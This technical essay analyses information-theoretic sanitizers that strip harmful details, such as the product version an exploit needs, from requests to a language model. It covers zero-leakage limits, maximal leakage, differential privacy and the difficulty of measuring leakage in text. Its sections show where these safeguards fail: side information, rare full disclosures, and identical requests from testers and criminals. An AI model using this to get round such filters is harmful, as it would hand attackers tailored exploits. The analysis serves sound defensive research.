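| 1 | 69.8% | first kind (67.5%) or second kind (32.5%) |
| 2 | 15.4% | first kind (18.75%) or third kind (81.25%) |
| 3 | 14.8% | second kind (15.6%) or fourth kind (84.4%) |

For example, when Z = 1, the chance that S = 1 is 0.675 × 30% + 0.325 × 80% = 46.25%. The sanitizer achieves this by sending Z = 1 for about 94% of requests of the first kind and 91% of the second. It always sends Z = 2 for the third kind and Z = 3 for the fourth.

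The request contains 1.75 bits, and this representation keeps 0.915 of them at zero leakage. The ceiling, H(X|S), is 1.622 bits. A reader of Z can name the kind of request correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common kind. Rassouli and Gündüz print 0.906 instead of 0.915 and 1.306 instead of 1.622, but the values here follow from their matrix. Their 0.906 probably comes from writing the remaining uncertainty as 0.8437 instead of 0.8347.

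A more obvious method groups requests that imply the same probabilities for S. A sanitizer can safely reveal which request within a group it received, as long as it hides which group. This method would have released nothing in this example, because no two kinds of request imply the same probabilities. The linear program succeeds because it also mixes requests that shift the probabilities of S in opposite directions. Rassouli and Gündüz proved that the linear program always releases at least as much as the grouping method.

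The number of extreme distributions can grow very quickly with the number of requests, so the first stage may be slow even though the second is easy. The method can also fail if the designer caps the total information I(X;Z) to limit leakage about secrets that nobody thought to list. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) show in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* that a cap above a critical value does not change the maximum useful information, and a linear program still finds the solution. Below that value, they use an iterative algorithm and prove that it converges to a solution that no small change would improve to first order, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

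### A sanitizer that can see the harmful part

The example with two classes of flaw and two product versions shows how much separation depends on the sanitizer's input. U is again the class of flaw, and S is the product version, which matches the class in 89% of requests. U is therefore a fair bit, and S is a copy of U flipped with probability 0.11.

| At zero leakage | Useful bits, I(U;Z) |
|---|---|
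| Ceiling H(U\|S) | 0.50 |
| Best sanitizer that sees both U and S | 0.22 |
| Best sanitizer that sees only U | 0 |

The ceiling is the half bit from the previous section, and the zero in the last row follows from the null-space condition. The columns of P(S|U), (0.89, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.89), are not multiples of each other, so the only null vector is zero. This means any information about the class also reveals something about the version.

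A sanitizer with access to both the class and the version can compensate. A request is matched if its class and version go together in the usual way. The sanitizer always names the class in the 11% of requests that are mismatched. It also names the class in about one in eight matched requests, chosen at random, which make up another 11% of all requests. Otherwise, it sends a blank. When the model receives a class name, the request is equally likely to be matched or mismatched, so both versions are equally likely. A blank also gives no information about the version. The model learns the class in 22% of requests and gets no information about it in the rest, so I(U;Z) = 0.22.

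To see that no sanitizer does better, think of Z as a list that gives a class for each version. A list might read "the first class, whichever version it is", which reveals U. Or it might read "the first class for the older version and the second class for the newer", which reveals U only to someone who knows S. The blank has the second meaning. For lists like this, a reader is as uncertain about U as about S. The best sanitizer therefore uses lists of the first type as often as possible. When S has two values, Coban and colleagues proved that the maximum is

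H(U) − r·H(S),

where r is the total variation distance between the distributions of U for the two values of S. With two classes, r is simply the difference in how often a class occurs, 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. Since both entropies are one bit, the maximum is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

The result also agrees with the limit on error rates from the previous section. A model that has to guess the class is right whenever the sanitizer passes it on and half of the time otherwise, so it is wrong in 39% of requests, which is the lowest possible error rate when the version is completely hidden. However, honest users are affected unequally. The sanitizer always passes on the class for those with an unusual combination of class and version, but only one time in eight for those with the usual combination.

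In the four-kind example, the same formula gives 1.39 bits for a sanitizer that also sees S, compared with 0.915 for one that sees only the request. When S has more than two values, the best zero-leakage sanitizer with access to both parts is again found by solving a linear program, as *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (2023) explains. The unknowns are the probabilities of the lists. With three values of S and two of U, there are 2³ = 8 lists, and each further value of S doubles that number.

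The order of a sanitizer's steps therefore matters. If it deletes the version number first, it no longer has the information it needs to clean the remaining text. In the example, it then can't pass on any information about the class without leaking.

### Gaussian variables

Access to the harmful part matters just as much for continuous quantities. Two variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Rassouli and Gündüz proved that if U and S are jointly Gaussian and correlated at all, a sanitizer that sees only U cannot reveal anything about U without also leaking something about S.

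For each value of U, the harmful variable S follows a Gaussian bell curve of fixed width, centred on a point proportional to U. A reader's distribution for S is therefore a blurred version of their distribution for U. In theory, Gaussian blurring can be undone exactly, because it weakens every frequency in a signal but never removes one. So if two values of Z lead to the same distribution for S, they also lead to the same distribution for U. This means that any representation Z that is independent of S must also be independent of U.

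If the sanitizer also has access to S, it can write U as a multiple of S plus noise that is independent of S, and send only the noise. The noise contains no information about S but −log₂|ρ| bits about U, where ρ is the correlation between S and U. That is one bit for a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for a correlation of 0.9.

The impossibility result applies only to exactly Gaussian data. *Vector balancing in convex order* (2026) constructs distributions that are close to Gaussian and have the same covariance as the Gaussian. With these distributions, a sanitizer that sees only the useful data can release unlimited information at zero leakage. A designer therefore can't determine from the covariance of U and S whether perfect privacy is possible.

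Rassouli and Gündüz give a simple example of an unlimited release. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 if S has one value, and between 0 and 2 if S has the other. The digits after the decimal point have the same distribution in both cases, so the sanitizer can send any number of them. Each digit adds to I(X;Z), whether or not it is useful. So for continuous data, a large number of retained bits is weak evidence that the representation is helpful.

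### When a sanitizer can reach the ceiling

At zero leakage, the exact formula from the previous section reduces to

I(U;Z) = H(U|S) − H(U|S,Z) − I(S;Z|U).

A sanitizer that sees both parts can always avoid the first loss, H(U|S,Z), by using the lists introduced above, because a list and the true value of S together determine U. This result is called the functional representation lemma. To reach the ceiling, the sanitizer must also make the second loss, I(S;Z|U), zero, which means that Z must be independent of S once U is known.

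But a sanitizer with access only to U could produce such a Z. Access to the harmful part therefore never determines whether the ceiling is reachable, though it can make a large difference when the ceiling isn't reachable. Coban and colleagues also show that whether the ceiling is reachable depends only on how U is distributed for each value of S, not on how common those values are.

The ceiling is reachable only if, for each u, P(u|s) is the same for every value s that allows u. If Z is a list w that the sanitizer makes from U alone, the probability of w given s is P(u|s)·P(w|u), where u is the list's entry for s. Zero leakage requires this product to be the same for every s. When two values of S both allow the same u, any list made from that u must have u as its entry for both. The factor P(w|u) is then the same in both products, so P(u|s) must also be equal for the two values.

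So each value of U must have the same probability under every value of S for which it is possible. Distributions with this property are called singular. The classes and versions don't have this property because a class has probability 0.89 for one version and 0.11 for the other, which is why the best sanitizer reached 0.22 bits instead of 0.5.

If either S or U has only two values, passing the test is also sufficient. For example, suppose that half of all users mention their version, regardless of which of the two versions they have, and that U is the version mentioned or "none". Each version appears as the value of U with probability ½ among users who have it and 0 among users who have the other, while "none" has probability ½ in both groups. The sanitizer can reach the ceiling by reporting only whether the user mentioned a version, which keeps H(U|S) = 1 bit and leaks nothing. However,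 this doesn't help an administrator who needs the version itself.

When S and U each have three possible values, a distribution can pass the test and still fail to reach the ceiling. For example, let S be an administrator's operating system and U the tool they use to install patches. Each of the three systems supports two of the three tools, and its users choose between them equally often.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
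|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| System 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| System 3 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Every positive entry is ½, so the distribution is singular. If a list assigns tool A to system 1, it must also assign tool A to system 2, which supports the same tool. It can assign either tool B or tool C to system 3. Tool B would also have to go to system 1, and tool C to system 2, but both systems already have tool A. No list that assigns tool A to system 1 works, so a sanitizer can't reach the ceiling.

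If all three systems are equally common, the ceiling is one bit. A sanitizer that has access to both the tool and the system can keep ⅔ of a bit. Each list it uses contains two different tools, which reduces the uncertainty about the tool from log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits to log₂3 − ⅔ ≈ 0.92 bits. ⅔ of a bit is the maximum because no list can have the same tool for all three systems. A sanitizer that has access only to the tool can keep no information, because the matrix's only null vector is zero.

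### The difficulty of checking

Lists are harder to work through for larger tables. Each value of U covers the values of S that allow it, and a suitable list must cover every value of S exactly once. Reaching the ceiling requires a mixture of such lists with the right probabilities. The NP-completeness result in the previous section means that deciding whether such a mixture exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

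Coban and colleagues proved it by turning a well-known problem into a question about the ceiling. The problem is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that linked points always differ. Choosing a value of U corresponds to giving a point a colour. Each link has a separate value of S for each colour, and a point covers the value for its colour on all of its links. Two linked points can't have the same colour, because they would both cover the same value of S, which isn't allowed. Additional values of U cover the colours that a link leaves unused. A list therefore exists exactly when a colouring does. Shifting all the colours of one solution gives three lists, and using each a third of the time gives the right probabilities.

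The problem remains NP-complete even for simple-looking tables in which each value of S allows exactly three equally likely values of U and each value of U is compatible with at most five values of S.

The difficulty, however, comes from the number of values of S. Coban and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time for k values of S is proportional to 2ᵏ times a factor that grows only polynomially with the rest of the table. For 20 values, 2ᵏ is about a million, which is manageable, but for 100 values it is about 10³⁰. A designer can therefore check the condition if the harmful part is described in a few broad categories, but probably not if the description lists every combination of product, version and target.

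### Coming close to the ceiling

A sanitizer that sees both parts can often come close to the ceiling without any such check. The strong functional representation lemma, which Li and El Gamal (2017) proved in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, guarantees a representation with zero leakage and

I(U;Z) ≥ H(U|S) − log₂(I(S;U) + 1) − 4.

The guarantee of Zamani and colleagues in the previous section reduces to this one when the leakage budget is zero.

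In the proof, Z is a long random list of candidates for U, each with a random arrival time. For any value of S, a fixed rule divides each candidate's arrival time by the factor by which S makes that candidate more likely, then selects the candidate with the smallest result. The sanitizer has both U and S, so it can draw the list so that the rule selects the true U and the list is independent of S. Someone who has the list but not S doesn't know which candidate is right. But the right one tends to be among the earliest arrivals, so identifying it takes only about I(S;U) bits plus a logarithmic term, and Z preserves all the other information about U.

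Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, reduced the guaranteed loss. Two of the resulting bounds are

I(U;Z) > H(U|S) − log₂(I(S;U) + 2) − 1

and

I(U;Z) > H(U|S) − log₂(I(S;U) + 4) − 0.24.

If the two parts share 15 bits, the second of these bounds lowers the guaranteed loss from 8 bits to about 4.5. Little further improvement is possible. Li also proved that when the two parts share a large amount of information I, the guaranteed loss approaches log₂I + 0.08 bits, and no bound that depends only on I can have a constant below 0.08.

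For the single bit that names the class of flaw, even the new guarantees are negative numbers and therefore uninformative. For a longer useful part, they cover only how many bits are preserved, regardless of how important those bits are. If an attacker would also need to know which component contains the flaw, a representation could preserve nearly all of a long piece of source code but leave the model unsure which component that is.

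### Does variety in requests help?

A designer will usually list far fewer values for S than there are ways to phrase a request. The matrix P(S|X) then has more columns than rows, so a sanitizer can always release something at zero leakage. This does not by itself show that honest users can always get at least some help.

However, the theorem promises only information about X, not about U. For the useful part, Rassouli and Gündüz give a stricter condition. There must be a change in the probabilities of requests that leaves the distribution of S the same but alters the distribution of U. In matrix terms, some vector v must satisfy

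P(S|X)·v = 0 and P(U|X)·v ≠ 0.

No such change exists if U is a function of S, because then I(U;Z) ≤ I(S;Z) = 0, whatever the rest of the request contains. For example, suppose an administrator only needs to know which of two components has the flaw, and an attacker needs to know both the component and the operating system. A zero-leakage sanitizer can pass on the user's preferred language and writing style but nothing about the component. More varied wording would give it more to pass on, but nothing that helps with the repair.

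The condition can also fail when S doesn't determine U. In the example of classes and versions, let the request contain the class together with any amount of other text, and suppose that the text gives no further clue to the version once the class is known. Then for every request x,

P(first version | x) = 0.11 + 0.78 · P(first class | x).

A representation that leaves the average of the left side unchanged must do the same for the right side. It therefore contains no information about the class, even if there are a billion different requests.

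Giving the sanitizer access to S removes this obstacle. Rassouli and Gündüz proved that a sanitizer with access to both parts can release some information about U unless S determines U. But the amount may be very small. If the class and version matched in 99% of requests instead of 89%, the best sanitizer would keep 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 bits, equivalent to naming the class in one request out of fifty.

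Combining many requests seems to offer another way to separate the two parts. Calmon and colleagues proved that the smallest principal inertia component for n independent pairs of S and X equals that of one pair raised to the power n. With ten requests that each name a class, the component falls from 0.61 to about 0.007, so some representations leak very little for each bit they retain.

One of these representations records whether the number of requests about the first class is odd or even. It retains a full bit of information about the ten requests and leaks only about 0.005 bits about the ten versions. But nobody can use it to repair a server, because it contains no information about the class in any single request.

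## What does a limit on leaked bits protect against?

A developer who caps leakage at 0.1 bits doesn't yet know how often a model could work out a harmful detail, such as the product version an attack has to fit. Several theorems convert leakage into a limit on correct guesses. How much protection this limit gives in practice depends on how the leakage is spread over requests, what else the model has access to, and whether the developer can measure leakage.

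### From bits to correct guesses

Makhdoumi and colleagues proved a bound that covers many kinds of success at once. Suppose that a reader of Z assigns a probability to each value of S and then pays a cost that depends on these probabilities and on the true value. The cost might be 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, or the hours an attacker wastes on the wrong version. If its size never exceeds L, seeing Z lowers the average cost by at most

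2√2 · L · √I(S;Z),

where I(S;Z) is in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The proof has three steps.

1. Without Z, the reader makes the best choice for p(s). Any improvement after seeing z must come from the shift to p(s|z), so it is at most 2L times the sum of |p(s|z) − p(s)| over all s.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most √(2D), where D is the relative entropy between p(s|z) and p(s).
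3. The average of D over all z is I(S;Z), and the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average.

A leakage of 0.1 bits is 0.069 nats, for which the theorem limits the gain in the chance of a correct single guess to 0.74. If S is one of two equally common versions, this limit rules nothing out, because even full disclosure would only raise that chance from 50% to 100%. The theorem is loose here because it allows for any bounded cost function. For a single guess, the same steps give a bound of √(I(S;Z)/2), a quarter as large, so the reader is right at most 69% of the time. Because of the square root, a developer must cut the leakage to a hundredth to cut the possible gain to a tenth.

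Fano's inequality, which Calmon and colleagues also use, takes the number of possible values into account. If S has m values and the best guess from Z is wrong with probability e, then

h(e) + e · log₂(m − 1) ≥ H(S) − I(S;Z).

The right side is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Z. The left side is an upper bound on that uncertainty. It adds h(e) bits for whether the guess is right to the uncertainty among the other m − 1 values when it is wrong. For two equally common versions and 0.1 bits of leakage, h(e) must be at least 0.9, so the guess is right at most 68% of the time. A sanitizer that states the version but gets it wrong in 32% of requests reaches this limit. The sanitizer from the earlier example, which names the class of flaw in a fifth of requests, also leaks 0.1 bits, but its reader guesses correctly only 58% of the time.

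The range is much wider when S has more values. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common versions and the sanitizer leaks one of the 10 bits. If the leak halves the list of candidates, the share of correct guesses rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. But Fano's inequality allows a share of up to 16.4%, and a sanitizer that names a version and is right 16.4% of the time leaks exactly one bit.

Calmon and colleagues also show that the reader's advantage over guessing without Z never exceeds the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of S can have with any function of Z. This holds whether the reader is guessing S itself or a function of S, such as whether the version is older than a certain release. In the example where the sanitizer names the class in a fifth of requests, the maximal correlation is 0.35 and the actual advantage is 0.08.

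### When the average misleads

Suppose that S is a 20-bit detail with about a million equally likely values. A sanitizer normally removes it, but in one request out of 10,000, chosen at random, it passes on the whole detail. The leakage is 20/10,000 = 0.002 bits and the maximal correlation is 0.01, so the sanitizer looks safe by both measures. On average it is, since a reader of Z guesses the detail correctly about once in 10,000 requests. But if the system receives a million harmful requests a day, about 100 of them reach the model with the detail intact.

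*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example by Geoffrey Smith in which the average even ranks two systems the wrong way round. For a random 64-bit secret, one program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and outputs "1" otherwise. This leaks about 8.2 bits, and an attacker has at least a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the secret. Another program always outputs the first nine bits, which leaks 9 bits but gives the attacker only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) explains that mutual information corresponds to an attacker who can guess any number of times, whereas a realistic attacker may have only one try.

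Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. For a harmful part S and a representation Z, it is

log₂ Σ_z max_s P(z|s).

A maximal leakage of ℓ bits means seeing Z multiplies the probability of a correct guess by at most 2^ℓ. The guarantee covers S and every other fact that is related to Z only through S, so the developer doesn't need to know which of these facts the misuser is after. It also holds if the misuser picks a target after seeing Z, makes several guesses or needs only an approximate answer. Maximal leakage is never lower than the average leakage, I(S;Z), and can be any number of times larger. For example, if S has two equally common versions and Z gives the wrong one 49% of the time, the maximal leakage is about a hundred times the average leakage.

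*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) defines a stricter measure that applies the same idea to each representation z separately. It is the logarithm of the highest lift, the largest factor by which seeing z raises the probability of any harmful detail. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) studies sanitizers that keep this measure below a limit for every z that can occur, however rare.

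The following sanitizers for the 1,024 versions all leak one bit on average.

| What Z contains | Correct guesses | Maximal leakage | Highest pointwise leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| which half of the list the version is in | 0.2% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| the version in a tenth of requests, otherwise a blank | 10.1% | 6.7 bits | 10 bits |
| a version that is right 16.4% of the time | 16.4% | 7.4 bits | 7.4 bits |

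The sanitizer that fails on one request in 10,000 has a maximal leakage of 6.7 bits and a pointwise leakage of 20 bits. Maximal leakage is lower because it still averages over representations. Issa and colleagues assume a designer who tolerates full disclosure if it is rare enough, so a developer who can't tolerate even rare full disclosure needs a pointwise limit.

Maximal leakage is practical for a system whose users change because, like zero leakage, it doesn't depend on how common each possible value of S is. This holds as long as users with each value word their requests as before.

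### What stricter limits cost

Local differential privacy is stricter still and doesn't refer to S at all. For any two requests x and x′, it requires

P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · P(z|x′)

for every representation z. Replacing the whole request with a different one therefore barely changes what the model receives. The guarantee holds for every distribution of requests and every definition of the harmful part, but it restricts useful differences between requests just as much as harmful ones.

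The example with two classes of flaw shows how much useful information is lost under a limit on leaked bits. The class matches the product version in 89% of requests, and the sanitizer sees only the class. With a limit of 0.1 bits, the best sanitizer can keep the following amounts of the one useful bit.

| Measure limited to 0.1 bits | Useful bits kept |
|---|---|
| Average leakage, I(S;Z) | 0.2 |
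| Maximal leakage | 0.09 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | 0.006 |
| Local differential privacy | 0.0009 |

The rows offer different levels of protection, since a limit of 0.1 bits for every representation is much stricter than a limit of 0.1 bits on average. But the pointwise limit also rules out the simplest method, because naming the class in even one request raises the probability of one version from 50% to 89%, a pointwise leakage of 0.83 bits. The sanitizer therefore has to misreport the class in about 45% of requests.

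For text, developers often apply differential privacy to one word at a time, which keeps the text more useful. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) reports a task score of 71.8 on original text and between 61.0 and 64.8 after such a method replaced words at random, with ε between 1 and 3. However, the limit applies to each word separately, so a whole request can leak more. Suppose that 25 words each hint at the version, and the sanitizer reports each hint correctly 62% of the time, which differential privacy allows for a two-valued hint at ε = 0.5. A majority vote over the 25 reports would be right about 90% of the time. Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019), in *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*, note that when entries in a dataset depend on each other, differentially private mechanisms can leak an unlimited amount of information, however small ε is.

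A developer could also require only that Z doesn't make guesses of S more accurate. *Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can preserve useful information where full independence would preserve none. For example, if 95% of users have the newer version and Z names the wrong version 10% of the time, the best guess is "newer" whichever version Z names. Z still leaks 0.12 bits, and if it names the older version, the probability that the user has the older version rises from 5% to 32%.

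This matters if an attack depends on a more specific detail than the version, such as the build. Suppose the newer version has 19 builds and the older has one, and all 20 are equally common. An attacker who guesses the build is right 5% of the time without Z and 9% of the time with it. Maximal leakage accounts for this increase because it allows for a factor of 1.8.

### When the reader has another fact

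A representation Z that is independent of S can still reveal S to a reader who knows one more fact. In the first section's example with two equally common versions, a fair coin toss K decides whether Z names the correct version or the other one. Neither Z nor K alone carries any information about the bit S, but together they determine it. Rassouli and colleagues use the same construction to release a property of two data points without revealing either of them.

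The chain rule gives the total for a reader with both facts:

I(S;Z,K) = I(S;K) + I(S;Z|K).

The last term is the sanitizer's contribution, which is one bit in this example. Maximal leakage and its pointwise version don't measure this contribution, because both are zero when Z is independent of S. Issa and colleagues define a conditional form of maximal leakage that can measure it, but the developer has to specify K. Local differential privacy rules out this Z if the request contains K, because changing S but not K would change Z completely.

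Some of the zero-leakage sanitizers in the previous section have the same weakness. One of them takes both the class of flaw and the product version as input, and sends a blank only when the two go together in the usual way. If the user named the class in an earlier message, the model can combine it with the blank and identify the version with certainty. This happens in 78% of requests, and the leakage given the class is 0.28 bits instead of 0. A sanitizer that works from the class alone doesn't have this weakness, because its output adds nothing for someone who already knows the class. But in this example, it can't pass on anything useful at zero leakage.

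*A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested how much attackers could recover from sanitized records when they already knew a few facts about each one. Measured by similarity in meaning, those facts alone revealed 20% of the original information in MedQA, a set of medical questions, and 35% in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. When the attackers also had text sanitized without differential privacy, they recovered between 45% and 74%. The increase is the relevant figure for judging a sanitizer because it excludes what the attackers could infer from the facts alone. However, it measures similarity in meaning and can't be converted into bits.

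### What the model adds

A language model brings a great deal of other information to the request. The request contains the question and details of the user's situation, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, hold general knowledge about software and attacks. Let M stand for the weights, any other material available to the model and the random choices it makes while writing. The answer A depends on Z and M, so

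I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z,M) = I(S;Z) + I(S;M|Z).

The data processing argument from the first section requires the last term to be zero. It is zero if M is independent of the pair (S, Z). Independence from S alone isn't enough, because the coin in the masked-bit example is also independent of S.

Weights that the developer fixed before the user wrote the request normally meet this condition. A memory of the user's earlier conversations, or further training on documents from the user's company, may violate it. General knowledge of which classes of flaw tend to occur in which versions doesn't, because the definition of leakage already assumes a reader who knows the joint distribution.

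If leakage is zero and M is independent, the answer has the same distribution for every value of S, so the model can't tailor the answer to the harmful part of the request. But it can still give everyone the same dangerous answer. Suppose a product has five versions and the model responds to every question about memory errors with working exploits for all five. Then I(S;A) is zero, but every misuser gets the exploit he needs.

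The model can also default to the most common case. If 95% of servers run the same version, an exploit for that version will work on 95% of them without any leakage. Issa and colleagues point out that the designer cannot control the probability of a correct guess without Z, and that a leakage limit only restricts how much Z can multiply that probability.

A limit on leakage protects most when the harmful part is hard to guess and missing from the model's training data, such as the layout of a private network or the user's own unpublished code. It protects little when the harmful part is a choice between a few public options. To limit dangerous content that the model supplies from its training, a developer has to examine the answers or remove knowledge from the weights.

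### Estimating leakage from samples

These calculations assume that the joint distribution is known, but in most practical settings it isn't, as Calmon and colleagues acknowledge. The developer then has to estimate leakage from a sample of requests with known values of S, together with the sanitizer's output for each.

Counting works if S and Z have few possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sufficient number of samples, which grows with the number of values of S times the number of values of Z. With 20 harmful details (S) and 1,000 possible representations (Z), about 2.8 million requests are enough to keep the total error in the estimated probabilities below 0.1 with 95% confidence. But if Z is a ten-word sentence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it has 10⁴⁰ possible values.

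At that scale, almost every rewritten prompt occurs only once in the sample, so counting can lead to opposite conclusions. Each prompt appears with a single value of S, so the estimated uncertainty H(S|Z) is zero and the sanitizer appears to leak everything. If the developer instead uses the counts to guess S for new prompts, the guesses are no better than chance because none of those prompts is in the sample, and the sanitizer appears to leak nothing.

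Cherubin and colleagues avoid this problem by training classifiers to guess the secret, since a classifier can learn from similar outputs as well as identical ones. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples to reach an accurate estimate, while a nearest-neighbour classifier needed 333. In a system designed to mislead the classifier, the classifier needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908. They also show that no estimator can guarantee accuracy for every system from a finite sample. If a classifier guesses S well, the sanitizer leaks, but a failed guess doesn't rule out a leak because a better classifier may succeed.

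McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a related limit. If a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution, its result will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. With a million samples, that is 47 bits, so an auditor can't use such a method to prove that a sanitizer leaks hundreds of bits.

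To show that a sanitizer is safe, a developer needs an upper bound on leakage, and rare failures make that bound hard to establish. McAllester and Stratos point out that N samples miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. A test of 10,000 requests, for example, has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one request out of 10,000. If that failure leaks 20 bits, the average leakage is 0.002 bits per request, but if it leaks 10,000 bits of source code, the average is 1 bit. A test that finds no failures therefore can't establish a low average unless something else limits how much a single request can leak.

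Recent estimators do better on some data, but their errors can still be large. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) compared several of them on a problem where the true mutual information is 4 bits. The best version of one method gave 3.5 bits with 16,384 samples and 1.1 bits with 256. Two versions of another gave 131 and 412 bits with 16,384 samples. *InfoBridge* (2025) introduced a method that was more accurate at high mutual information, and found that several common estimators failed to capture high values even with 100,000 training samples.

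Before estimating mutual information for text, researchers usually convert each passage into a vector. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) did this with film reviews and then compressed each vector to 16 numbers. By the data processing inequality, both steps can only remove information. Compression that preserves nearly all the information shared by one pair of variables could still lose a version number that a model would extract from the full text. A low estimate from the compressed vectors therefore doesn't show that the text is safe.

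### Deciding what counts as leakage in text

An accurate estimator would still need labels for U and S, and there is no agreed way to define either for ordinary requests. The definition of S changes how much a representation leaks. In the three-bit example from the second section, sending only a, the tool for installing patches, leaks nothing about the flawed component and the operating system. But if attackers can also exploit the patching tool, a becomes part of S and the same representation leaks one bit.

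*Contrastive Privacy* (Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine, 2026) treats this as a basic obstacle. It distinguishes concepts whose properties a computer can list efficiently, such as a face, from abstract ones, such as anything that could identify a person. It assumes that there is generally no efficient way to list the properties of an abstract concept. "Anything that would help to attack this server" is also an abstract concept.

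Their test therefore doesn't need a list. It takes a reference text known to contain the sensitive concept, sanitizes it, and compares another sanitized text with both versions of the reference. If that text is closer in meaning to the original version than to the sanitized one, it may still contain traces of the concept. Bissias and colleagues tested four commercial or open tools for removing personal information on 1,841 emails that mentioned Ken Lay, the former head of Enron. All four failed. For three of them, the worst cases included an email that still contained his name, and for the fourth, other facts identified him even though his name was gone.

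They call the test a diagnostic rather than an unconditional guarantee, because the result depends on the model that measures similarity. For an invented person, a standard model detected no remaining traces until it was trained further on that person. A misuser's model might likewise detect clues that the developer's test model misses.

Other recent work also relies on a particular model or list:

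- *Privasis* (2026) asks an evaluator model to guess each removed attribute from the sanitized text. It also checks whether the useful attributes are still there, since an empty text would pass any leakage test.
- *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) describes its loop as certified, but its claim covers only the declared identifiers and the indirect ones that its extraction step finds.
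- *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) derives the highest possible success rate for recovering the original words. This covers every attack of that kind, but it assumes known probabilities for the words, their replacements and the surrounding context. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) applies these bounds to text that a language model has rewritten.

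None of these methods bounds I(S;Z) for free text without such assumptions. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) concludes that people often overestimate how well sanitization works, because the remaining context lets a model infer what the sanitizer removed.

A developer can avoid the estimation problem by restricting the sanitizer's output, because maximal leakage never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. If the sanitizer replaces every request with one of 16 fixed questions, it leaks at most 4 bits about anything in the request. This holds for any distribution of requests and any definition of S, so proving it requires no data. But the same limit applies to U, so at most 4 bits of an honest user's request reach the model.

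## What if an honest user and a misuser send the same request?

So far, S has stood for harmful content, meaning the details of a request that a harmful answer needs. But people also call a request harmful because of what the sender plans to do with the answer. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, and a criminal who wants to rob that company may ask for the same exploit in the same words. A sanitizer works by deleting content, so it can't separate requests that differ only in a purpose the text doesn't reveal.

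### Purpose as a separate variable

Let R be the sender's purpose, with R = 1 for a misuser and R = 0 for an honest user. Suppose that each possible request is equally common in both groups, so P(x|R = 1) = P(x|R = 0) for every x. R is then independent of X. The sanitizer has only X to work from, so

I(R;Z) ≤ I(R;X) = 0.

The same holds for anything else a system computes from the text alone, including the model's answer and a safety classifier's output.

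Real groups of users are unlikely to match so exactly, but a similar limit applies to any single request x that both groups sometimes send. By Bayes' rule, the odds that its sender is a misuser are

P(R = 1|x) / P(R = 0|x) = [P(R = 1) / P(R = 0)] × [P(x|R = 1) / P(x|R = 0)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common x is among misusers than among honest users. A high ratio gives a developer reason to be careful with x. But the odds that the sender is a misuser are the same for everyone who sends x, so a system that sees only the text can't favour honest senders. If it randomizes its answers, misusers have the same chance of getting a helpful one as honest users do.

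The purpose R can't simply replace S in the privacy funnel either. If R is independent of the request X, the sanitizer Z = X leaks nothing about R but still gives the misuser everything he asked for. The leakage budget therefore has to apply to content.

A sanitizer can sometimes separate helpful from harmful information even when an honest user and a misuser send the same request. In the earlier three-bit example, an administrator and an attacker might both name the patching tool, the flawed component and the operating system. Only the attacker needs the operating system, so the sanitizer can drop it for both without knowing who is asking.

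The penetration tester, however, needs the component and the operating system, just as the attacker does. The useful information U and the harmful information S are then the same variable, so I(U;Z) = I(S;Z) for every sanitizer, as in the funnel's extreme case where leakage equals retained information. The sanitizer can therefore only choose how much of this information everyone gets.

### Choosing a level of detail

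The best choice depends on the share of misusers, π, and on how much each level of detail helps or harms. The average value of an answer is

(1 − π) × benefit to an honest user − π × harm by a misuser.

The benefits and harms in this table are invented and use the same scale. Harm means how much more damage a misuser could do with the answer than without it.

| Answer | Benefit | Harm | Value at π = 0.01% | Value at π = 1% | Value at π = 10% |
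|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| explanation of the flaw | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| proof of concept | 9 | 102 | 9.0 | 7.9 | −2.1 |
| working exploit | 10 | 2,102 | 9.8 | −11.1 | −201.2 |

The system should give everyone the exploit if one sender in 10,000 is a misuser, the proof of concept if one in 100 is, and the explanation if one in ten is.

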